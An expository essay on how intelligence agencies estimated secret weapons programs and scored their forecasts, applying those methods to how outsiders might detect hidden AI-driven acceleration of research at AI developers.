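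The estimators came to believe that the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred well-protected ones would do. Analysts who mirror-image still have to choose which part of their own side to copy, and the estimators copied American deterrence theory rather than American practice. The United States was then deploying more than 1,000 missiles for the same purpose, and Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the estimators didn't expect the Soviet Union to want as many.

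The embarrassment of the missile gap may also have made analysts cautious about another false alarm. In the payoff example, if a false alarm becomes as bad as a missed threat, the threshold for a warning rises from 5 percent to 50 percent. This would fit the high estimates before 1961 and the low ones afterwards. But one can explain almost any error by supposing that analysts feared the opposite error more, so this explanation would need separate evidence of what they feared at the time. Garthoff offers none for the 1960s.

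He does say that the low estimates later led critics to decide the CIA was complacent, as the Soviet force exceeded one forecast after another.

### Team B

In 1976 some of these critics got a chance to write their own estimate. Hard-line members of a presidential advisory board had asked for outsiders to assess the same secret evidence as the official estimators. One CIA director refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the main panel, known as Team B, which studied Soviet objectives.

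Team B accused the official estimators of something close to mirror imaging. It argued that Soviet leaders did not accept the American view that neither side could win a nuclear war, and that they might soon expect to have enough military superiority to challenge the West directly. But rejecting the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans did not reveal what they did think. Team B described the Soviet Union as preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable".

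Garthoff finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B predicted 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It expected a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which never appeared. It saw no economic limit on the Soviet build-up, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. It also considered the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of finding submarines without sound ominous, but no such threat emerged.

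The most consequential argument was about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which analysts measure by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. According to Podvig, in 1974 American agencies put this radius at no better than about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. A separate panel in the same exercise thought the missiles were more accurate, and later official estimates lowered the figure to about 400 metres. For an improved version that the Soviets began testing in 1977, the agencies estimated 220 to 280 metres.

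According to Soviet records, the first version was accurate to about 650 to 700 metres and the improved one to 350 to 400. So the agencies had already overrated the first version's accuracy before the panel criticised them, and the revision took them further from the truth. Garthoff says the agencies had tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, but he relied on a 1989 CIA review, whereas Podvig had the Soviet figures.

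A difference of 150 metres matters a great deal when the target is a missile in a concrete silo. Suppose a warhead destroys the silo if it lands within 300 metres. If the accuracy figure is c metres, the chance of this is

1 − 0.5^((300/c)²)

For c = 250 the chance is 63 percent, and for c = 400 it is 32 percent. If the Soviet Union aimed two reliable warheads at each of 1,000 American silos, about 140 silos would survive in the first case and about 460 in the second. Errors like this encouraged fears of a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when a Soviet first strike might destroy most of America's land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991, a decade later than American agencies had reported. Even then, American submarines and bombers could have struck back.

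It is less clear how far the outsiders were to blame. Podvig thinks Team B influenced the later estimates. Garthoff says the analysts raised their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy because tests in 1977 and 1978 looked better than they had expected. Both could be true, since analysts who have been publicly accused of complacency are more likely to read ambiguous test results as alarming.

Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, defends the Team B exercise in comments published with Garthoff's history. He accepts that Team B got some things wrong, but thinks it forced analysts to face the possibility that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently. Richard Betts of Columbia University thought the exercise should have been an organised contest between two sets of biases, and regretted that it ended before the two sides had fully confronted each other. The Jeremiah panel also wanted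 outsiders to challenge official assumptions, but the choice of outsiders matters. Critics had asked for Team B because they already thought the estimates understated the threat, so it could test for only that kind of error.

CIA analysts later found a different source of exaggeration. In 1982 they noticed that each forecast of a new Soviet weapon looked reasonable by itself, but building all the weapons would have required an unlikely surge in spending. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official forecasts of Soviet warheads were too high. The analysts could not tell which weapons the Soviet Union would cut, so they had no particular forecast to correct. By 1986 they had a method for lowering the total without identifying those weapons, and the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's estimate. The footnote was left out, and the overestimates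 continued.

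## How often intelligence estimates of secret programs were right

The missile gap and Iraq estimates are famous because they were badly wrong. Such cases can help explain how agencies make mistakes, but not how often they make them. Correct estimates get less attention because legislatures and reporters mostly investigate failures. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, says the CIA has written many estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons but has been reluctant to release them.

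Some researchers have therefore collected large sets of estimates, both accurate and inaccurate, and counted how many were right. By one count, American agencies were right about fewer than half of the nuclear programs they assessed, while by another they were right well over 90 percent of the time.

### The agencies' own attempt

The agencies wrote nearly 150 validity studies between 1955 and 1962 to check their own accuracy (Marchio 2016, *How Good Is Your Batting Average?*). Most found the estimates' main conclusions "substantially correct" or something similar, but they gave no percentages, and Marchio found no standard test for what counted as correct. Sherman Kent later admitted that his office was relieved when the effort petered out.

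In 1969 Kent's former deputy, Abbot Smith, argued that a full tally of the estimates' accuracy would not be worth doing. By then the estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments. Many were conditional, and the American government sometimes reacted to a forecast in a way that stopped it from coming true. Others were so easy that a high score would mean little. In the 1970s, officials scored political forecasts for a year and found that half of the events never resolved either way.

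Estimates of secret programs were also hard to check later. When reviewers returned to the estimates of Soviet guided missiles, they had too little new evidence to tell whether the estimates had been right.

### How to score a probability

If a general says he has a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses, he may have judged badly or had bad luck. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) explains that the usual solution is to look at many judgments together. Generals are well calibrated if they win about 70 percent of the battles they give a 70 percent chance of winning, and if the same holds for every other probability they give.

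A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not help anyone decide which countries to watch. If three out of ten countries will seek nuclear weapons, a forecaster who gives each a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished those three from the other seven.

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For each forecast, take the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all N forecasts:

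Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 percent gives 0.25. The forecaster who says 30 percent for all ten countries scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. One who says 80 percent for the right three and 10 percent for the others scores about 0.02. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. A forecast of 60 percent adds 0.36 to the sum if the event doesn't happen, while one of 95 percent adds 0.90.

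Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011 against what happened. The analysts judged the actual outcome more likely than not in 94 percent of cases. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the events' overall frequency. Their main fault was caution, since events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted. But these were general political forecasts, mostly for the next year or less, while forecasts about secret nuclear programs often covered the next ten years.

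### Which countries wanted the bomb?

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored American judgments about whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons, using National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966 that covered 34 countries. Close to 80 percent of the 199 testable judgments were right. That figure is an average, and accuracy changed sharply, as Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* details.

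| Type of judgment | Right in 1957–58 | Right in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| All testable judgments | 49% of 43 | 87% of 156 |
| The country would seek the bomb | 44% of 32 | 84% of 51 |
| The country would not seek the bomb | 64% of 11 | 88% of 105 |
| Judgments stated as certain | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |
| Judgments stated as 75 percent likely | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |

The last two rows show calibration. In the 1950s, analysts were right only about half the time when they sounded certain. In the 1960s, events they called 75 percent likely happened almost exactly 75 percent of the time.

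Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures. Schneider (2020) reports in *Predicting nuclear weapons proliferation* that internal reviewers of the 1958 estimate faulted embassies for sending too little about the politics of nuclear decisions, and that the State Department then asked the embassies for more. Most of the countries in question were American allies, where officials had plenty of people to ask. The 1960 estimate correctly reported that West Germany and Sweden had no plans to build the bomb.

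The best evidence of learning is that the forecasts improved most for the countries that the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets in 1958. The Brier score for those countries, where lower is better, fell from 0.520 to 0.065. Giving every country the average rate would have scored 0.243, so the early forecasts were much worse than that simple method. Forecasts for the other countries improved much less, partly because they had been better to begin with, though that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

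Miller considers other explanations. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson cared more than Eisenhower about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but the estimates had already improved by 1960, before Kennedy took office and before the partial test ban treaty of 1963. New senior staff are also an unlikely explanation. Eight of the 13 members of the Board of National Estimates in 1958 had served in 1957, and the same was true in 1960, while accuracy rose from 56 to 92 percent between those two years.

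Satellites seem to explain little of the improvement in forecasts, although they are a more promising explanation because the Corona program began at about the right time. The nuclear programs Corona photographed were mainly in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, while forecasts improved for Western Europe, Canada and Japan. Only two of the photographed countries, China and Israel, appeared in the estimates both before and after 1958, and forecasts got better for China but worse for Israel. Photographs of a reactor also can't show whether the country wants a bomb.

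The share of judgments too vague to score fell from about a quarter in 1957 and 1958 to about a fifth in the 1960s, so the analysts did not raise their score by hedging more with words like "might".

Some of these governments may have been undecided in 1958 and made up their minds by 1960, a possibility that is harder to rule out. If so, the embassies would have had no decision to uncover until the governments made one.

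The sample is also smaller than it looks because many of the judgments are about the same countries. Japan and West Germany account for 20 each, and once analysts understood West Germany, they could be right about it in every later estimate. Much of the improvement came from judgments about seven countries that the agencies had wrongly expected at least twice in the 1950s to seek the bomb.

Even in the good years the agencies made an important mistake about Israel. In their 1963 estimate, they predicted that Israel would try to build a nuclear weapon unless outside pressure prevented it. They dropped that forecast from the next year's estimate, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*. Israel began building its arsenal in 1967.

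Experts without access to secrets can also forecast the spread of nuclear weapons to some extent. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored forecasts made by specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think.

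### Overestimates in nine cases out of sixteen

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached a gloomier conclusion in their conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006), which examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. In 2010, four years before the finished study came out, Montgomery was saying that the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran (Koch, *Weapons grade*).

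Montgomery and Mount mainly blamed the influence of policy. Montgomery's example was North Korea. American warnings that it was enriching uranium became more ominous in the early 2000s, as relations worsened, and in 2010 he considered those warnings dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. The plant doesn't prove that the 2002 warnings were accurate, but it makes them hard to dismiss as a product of politics. The case also shows that judgments about an estimate's accuracy can change years after the estimate was made.

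Some statistical evidence supports the idea that policy distorts estimates. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compared American estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal with figures published after the Cold War, and found that more hawkish presidents received estimates that erred further on the high side. Secret reports could themselves have made presidents more hawkish, so Latham judged their views partly from speeches they gave before they had security clearance. Still, only nine presidents held office during the Cold War, so it is hard to separate the effect of their views from everything else that changed between presidencies.

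### Four intelligence services compared

In Good Authority, a political science publication, Alex Bollfrass summarises his comparison of how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. He calculates that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and the German estimates half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, though he calls Iraq a major exception.

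A score above 90 percent may overstate an agency's skill, since most countries are not building a bomb in any given year and an agency could do well by reporting that nothing had changed. The comparison between services is more informative because the Germans presumably faced many of the same easy questions and still did much worse.

Estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs, especially those that also produced nuclear energy. Collecting more information about them did not seem to make up for the difficulty. Although a large program may be easier to find, its size may make it harder to understand.

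Estimates of programs that relied heavily on imports were also less accurate, which surprised Bollfrass because outsiders should be able to track shipments. British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan, who bought equipment abroad for Pakistan, from early in his career but still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Libya and Iraq bought a lot of foreign help but never built a bomb. Montgomery says the parts on sale to secret programs were often very poor. Analysts who rely on a list of purchases can err in either direction, because it shows what a country owns but not whether its engineers can make it work.

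Estimates tended to be more accurate when a country's civilian nuclear plants were under international inspection, and more accurate still when the inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only check the accounts of declared plants make it harder to hide weapons work there. Formal commitments also helped, because analysts could learn something from which restrictions a government refused to accept, without simply believing its promise not to build the bomb.

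### Why the counts disagree

Miller scored estimates of intentions, whereas Montgomery and Bollfrass looked mostly at estimates of capabilities and progress. An agency can underestimate how close a country has come to a bomb and still wrongly predict that the country will finish one.

This may explain why Bollfrass found mostly underestimates after 1960 while Schneider says American agencies "consistently erred toward overestimation". Schneider studied forecasts that countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council examined why its recent estimates had predicted far too many nuclear states. It found that analysts had tended to assume a country's technical progress would continue steadily until it had a bomb, and that they had found political decisions too hard to forecast.

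Whether an estimate counts as right also depends on how success is defined. In 1964 the agencies expected India to build a bomb, and ten years later it tested a nuclear device. The National Security Archive treats this as a correct prediction, but Schneider counts it as an overestimate because India had no intention of deploying an arsenal. After India's test, the agencies began forecasting when countries could make any nuclear explosive, and by 1982 they were concentrating on which countries would build the facilities for one. Accuracy scores from different decades may therefore be based on forecasts of different things.

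The rate of overestimation also depends on whether one counts countries or estimates. Suppose agencies write ten estimates about each of 16 countries, and the only errors are two overestimates for each of nine countries. Overestimates then affect 9 of 16 countries (56 percent) but make up 18 of 160 estimates (11 percent). Montgomery and Mount also studied only states thought to have sought the bomb, so they left out cases where agencies correctly judged that a country never tried.

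Vague judgments are another source of disagreement. Miller left out 54 of them because nobody could say what would have made them wrong. If all 54 counted as failures, his overall score would fall from 78 percent to 62 percent. Counting them all as failures is too harsh, since analysts who don't know should say so, but a minister who needed an answer would not have got one from these judgments. Mandel and Barnes treated vague forecasts as 50 percent probabilities, which worsened the Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.097.

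### Programs nobody found

All of these studies depend on knowledge of what really happened. If a country had a secret program that has never come to light, an estimate that it had none counts as correct.

Even a few undiscovered programs could make an agency's miss rate look much lower than it is. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 have secret programs. An agency finds six of them and wrongly clears the other four, and only two of those four ever become known. Researchers will conclude that the agency was right about 98 countries and found six programs out of eight. In fact it was right about 96 and found six out of ten. Counting the two undiscovered programs barely changes the overall score, but it raises the share of programs missed from 25 to 40 percent.

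While a program remains secret, a correct estimate can also be scored as a false alarm. In 1988, anyone who believed the Soviet doctors would have scored the American judgment about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak that way. The error was not corrected until the Soviet Union ended.

These counts also leave out programs that nobody wrote an estimate about. In the 1970s nobody outside British intelligence seems to have asked whether GCHQ had invented public-key cryptography, so there is no forecast to count as wrong. The studies all cover nuclear weapons programs, which governments have watched closely since 1945 and which need reactors or enrichment plants. Estimates are probably less accurate for technologies that need neither and that fewer people are watching.

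## Which of these methods work on hidden AI research acceleration

AI research needs neither a reactor nor an enrichment plant, but far more people watch it than watched cryptography in the 1970s. The leading developers are famous companies, so outsiders already know that their programs exist and what they are for. They mostly want to know how fast the work is going. A speed-up that comes from AI doing more of the research stays hidden until it shows in the developer's products.

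AI research acceleration can stay hidden without anyone lying. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that the models behind the best-known AI products each spend months inside the company before release, where its researchers can use them. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme version in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants disagreed about how likely a huge acceleration was, but broadly agreed that one could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

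### What developers had disclosed by late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that a new model had quadrupled their output, and the company thought the real figure was a little lower.

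More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. In a public risk report that August, Anthropic described a large gain from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) was allowed to read. The central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but many readers would have imagined a much lower one.

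In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that this threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. She thinks the company had already crossed it.

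*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) collects statements from other developers. Google says AI generates half of its new code, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Neither statement shows how much faster that company's research has become.

### The old methods compared

| Method | What made it work | Does this hold for AI developers? | What it could show |
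|---|---|---|---|
| Missing papers | Scientists had been publishing and then stopped | Mostly not, since companies already keep many methods secret | Very little |
| Insiders | Someone knew the secret and could reach outsiders | Yes, because staff can travel, talk and change employers | Progress, and roughly how much AI contributes |
| Captured papers | An army or a spy reached the files | Only through leaks, hacking or lawsuits | Progress and methods |
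| Serial numbers | Factories numbered many similar products in order | No, because each company releases only a few models | Almost nothing, though other counts may help |
| Photographs | Different activities needed different-looking sites | Partly, since data centres are visible but their work is not | Size |
| Signals | Rockets had to radio their measurements to the ground | No, because research data can stay on private networks | Little without espionage |
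| Air samples | Nuclear explosions in the open air scattered debris | There is no real equivalent | Nothing |
| Tests and finished products | Outsiders could observe or examine them | Yes, once a company releases a model or its results | A minimum level of progress |

Missing papers are little help here because AI companies are already secretive about their most valuable work. According to Chan and colleagues, many leading developers stopped disclosing in 2024 how much computing they used for pretraining (the long first stage of training a model).

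Suppose a company would say nothing about its pace with probability 0.95 if its research had sped up and 0.90 if it hadn't. An outsider who initially put the chance of a speedup at 50 percent should raise it to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent, if the company says nothing. Outsiders would have more reason for suspicion if a company that had reported the same figure every quarter suddenly stopped, although cautious lawyers could also explain the change.

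Redactions are slightly more informative than ordinary silence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other developers. IBM's refusal to explain the tables in its cipher similarly suggested that the company knew something valuable. But a trade secret about training would be worth hiding even if AI had not helped discover it.

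### Insiders

Employees are probably the best source on hidden acceleration. They can leave, and California, where several leading companies are based, generally does not enforce noncompete agreements. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. A dramatic change in their daily work would be hard to keep from all their friends and future employers.

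Some employees of AI companies talk openly about their internal work, whereas a Soviet missile engineer would have risked his life by telling foreigners about his. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

Warning the public is harder for an employee than talking at a workshop. Toner and colleagues note that most legal protections for whistleblowers cover reports of illegal conduct, and speeding up research isn't illegal. A recent California law, SB 53, gives some protection specifically to employees of AI companies. Outsiders may also dismiss an employee's claim as hype, because they have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. Internal documents or records of the AI's work would be more persuasive, but sharing them would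 be legally riskier.

Honest insiders can also disagree, so an outsider who talks to only one may get a misleadingly simple account. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

Acceleration may itself leave fewer insiders who know what is happening, because a few people could direct thousands of AI agents. An AI agent doesn't change jobs or talk to journalists, and its owner can read everything it writes. Insiders may therefore be most useful early on, while AI is still mainly helping people rather than replacing them.

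Governments could also spy on AI developers. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider collecting intelligence on foreign developers outside their jurisdiction. AI companies are not especially hard targets, since Delaney and Acharya report that in 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about its model designs.

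### Counting code instead of tanks

The serial-number method fails here because an AI company releases only a handful of models, and its marketing staff can choose whether to call the next one 5.5 or 6. Even with a perfect count of models, an outsider would learn little about how quickly they were improving.

Outsiders can count other things, though. In July 2026 METR (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code to estimate how much faster its researchers had become. The calculation divides their work into coding and everything else. Let β be the share of time they spent coding before AI helped, g the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and σ a measure of how easily extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking about which experiment to run. If researchers divide their time as well as possible, their overall speed-up is

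U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Outsiders don't know g, only that code output rose eightfold, which also depends on how researchers changed their use of time. The calculation is simplest as σ approaches 1, because code output then rises by a factor of g and the formula becomes U = g^β. Researchers are now √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if they used to spend half their time coding, and about 1.7 times as productive if they spent a quarter of it coding. METR's note concluded that the true figure was plausibly above 2.

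At the other extreme, extra code can't substitute for anything else (σ = 0). Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could then at most double their output of useful code, even if coding became instantaneous. An eightfold rise would be impossible unless much of the new code were unnecessary. Some of it may well be, because people test more doubtful ideas when testing takes less effort. If useful code rose only fourfold, the 2.8 in the earlier example falls to 2.

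Ruggles and his colleagues could trust German serial numbers partly because factories had stamped them for other purposes. Anthropic chose to publish its code figure, and outsiders cannot collect their own sample to check it. Outsiders are also using it to infer the speed of research, though code is only one of the things researchers produce.

### Data centres from above

Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher identifies them and their chips as the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint. Photographs, along with purchases of chips and electricity, can help outsiders estimate how much computing power a company has. But a building full of chips looks the same from above whether the chips are training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. The missile analysts had a similar problem when they calculated what a Soviet factory could make without knowing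 what it had orders to make.

Outsiders could try to estimate how much computing a company keeps for itself by subtracting its customers' use from its total. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for a shift in computing towards AI systems that work inside the company, especially relative to those serving customers. They think outsiders could estimate the broad division from spending, but not the details. Suppose outsiders put a company's total computing at 100 units, give or take 20, and its customers' use at 60, give or take 15. That leaves 40 units for everything else, with an uncertainty of about √(20² + 15²) = 25 units if the two errors are independent. If AI systems doing research went from using 5 units to using 10, the change would be too small to detect.

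Research can also start with very little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 pretraining improvements used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing the experiments had used. About half would have been possible with at most eight H100s, widely used AI chips that fit eight to a server. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, trained their models on one machine with eight older chips. Scher calls a cluster of this size effectively undetectable.

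This probably understates what frontier research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out many failures and much of the later work to show that an idea still helps in a large model. He also had no data on innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had kept secret. The amount of hardware used to develop the innovations he studied roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas work well in small experiments and then disappoint at scale. A developer may be able to discover an idea with one server, but will usually need many more to learn whether to use it in its next model.

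AI-driven research needs chips to run the AI researchers as well as their experiments, so it should leave a larger footprint than the same research done by people. This could help expose a secret project that has no other reason to own thousands of chips. It would do much less to expose acceleration at a large company, which can run both in data centres it already uses for customers.

### Results from models nobody can buy

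Companies sometimes reveal a hidden model by announcing its results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Delaney and Acharya noted that the public would not get the model for months.

A proof of a famous unsolved problem would be stronger evidence of a hidden model, because it would be very hard to fake. Anyone could check the proof, and if mathematicians had been trying to solve the problem for decades, the company could hardly have secretly hired someone to do it.

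Either kind of result also shows that the model existed by a certain date. If the company releases the model five months later, it had the model to itself for at least that long.

But as with the tables in the Data Encryption Standard, outsiders can infer only a minimum level of capability. The company may have stronger models, or older results it hasn't published. A proof doesn't show that AI helped build the model that found it, since the company could have made the same advance with more chips or more people. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, while much of AI research involves deciding which questions are worth asking.

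A company that wanted to hide its progress could keep such results to itself, so a lack of published proofs would be poor evidence that its research had not sped up.

Released models are easier to study, though they come later. The research group Epoch AI compared trends in four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence in three of them that progress had sped up. The change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. So a clear acceleration in public scores doesn't necessarily mean that AI is doing more of the research.

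### What companies reveal to raise money and satisfy regulators

Groves could hide the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, but an AI company has to tell investors enough to persuade them to invest. It also wants customers and recruits, so it has reasons to advertise achievements that a military program would have hidden. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it wrote that it might soon cross its acceleration threshold. That statement is better evidence than an advertisement because misleading investors can be expensive.

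Outsiders can also track revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. With rates this different, combined growth rises even if neither company speeds up, because the faster-growing one becomes a larger share of the total. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

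Outsiders can also count a company's employees using sites such as LinkedIn, and the number of researchers might fall if AI were replacing them. But Chan and colleagues warn that people may become more valuable when AI can do most but not all of the research, so a company that is speeding up might hire more of them. Toner and colleagues add that if AI took over quickly, it could sideline employees before the company dismissed them.

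Regulators require some disclosure too. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report some information about computing, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Neither law is designed to measure how much AI has sped up research. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that outsiders depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases from the companies.

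A detailed safety report can still be unconvincing. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of AI, but METR thought the answers were weak evidence because of the sample and how the company had asked its questions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that companies have been the main source of information about both AI and its risks.

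An AI company may exaggerate its research acceleration to attract investors, as Toner and colleagues suggest, or understate it to avoid government intervention, as Chan and colleagues suggest. It may even do both at once for different audiences. Khrushchev's boasts exaggerated Soviet missile strength, but outsiders can't be sure whether an AI company's claims are too high or too low.

### When the company doesn't know either

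The discussion so far has assumed that someone inside the company knows its pace, but insiders may be partly uncertain too. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

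The cause was harder to determine than the pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, so even a spy with access to every file in the company would have found the question unresolved.

One way to measure how much AI speeds up work is an experiment in which some people use AI and others work without it. METR (2026) tried this with software developers and reported in February that more and more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made its benefits look smaller than they were. It was also hard to time people who were supervising several AI agents at once.

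Researchers' own estimates of their speedup don't settle it either. In informal polls that October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with overall progress being only twice as fast. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods, and finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If AI speeds up only the researchers, the search for better methods speeds up by less, and overall progress by less still. She estimates that doubling overall progress would at first require researchers to work four to nine times as fast, or about ten times as fast after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

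This depends heavily on how much researchers' work matters compared with experiments. Suppose better methods normally account for 60 percent of progress, and everyone in the company knows for certain that AI makes researchers seven times as fast. If the weight on their work is w and the weight on computing for experiments is 1 − w, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

0.4 + 0.6 × 7^w

The factor is about 1.5, 2.0 and 2.7 when w is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Scher says nobody has publicly established how much computing limits frontier research, so even knowing the researchers' speed exactly would leave a wide range.

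Forecasting the next year is harder still. At the CSET workshop, some participants expected each better model to speed up work on its successor. Others expected progress to level off when it reached the tasks AI couldn't do. Toner and colleagues found that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each side could explain away evidence against its view. Those who are optimistic about AI's abilities blame its failures at simple tasks on the software around it and expect a quick fix. Sceptics reply, when AI takes over another part of the research, that this part was unusually easy to specify and check.

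Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to improve the evidence, including how researchers spend their time, which decisions AI may make without approval, and computing's share of research spending. They suggest that outsiders start with the number of researchers and how computing is divided. Companies would have to collect most of the others. Many of the metrics would show automation only after it had happened.

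The metrics could also change little just before research speeds up greatly. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a company's research in almost no time, while people still do the other 10 percent at their old pace. The research can go at most 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times as fast as before. If AI's share rises by just nine points, to 99 percent, the limit becomes 100 times.

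## Detection delays, false alarms and inspection

Outsiders may discover that a developer's research has sped up, but too late to do much about it. The detection lag is the time from the start of a program, or of a step in it, until outsiders learn of it. In this table, it ranges from almost nothing to nearly 28 years. The dates for Iraq come from *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who went there in 1991.

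| What happened | How outsiders learned of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941: Roosevelt approves exploring an atomic bomb | October 1941: a spy's copy of the British report on the bomb reaches Moscow | Almost none |
| 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 3 September 1949: an American aircraft collects the dust | 5 days |
| June 1942: Germany gives up its attempt at a bomb | December 1944: Goudsmit reads the Strasbourg papers | 2½ years |
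| 1982: Iraq begins work on electromagnetic enrichment | May and June 1991: a defector and UN inspectors expose it | About 9 years |
| Mid-1970s: the Soviet Union starts building Biopreparat | October 1989: Pasechnik defects | About 15 years |
| January 1970: Ellis proves that public-key encryption is possible | December 1997: GCHQ announces it | Nearly 28 years |

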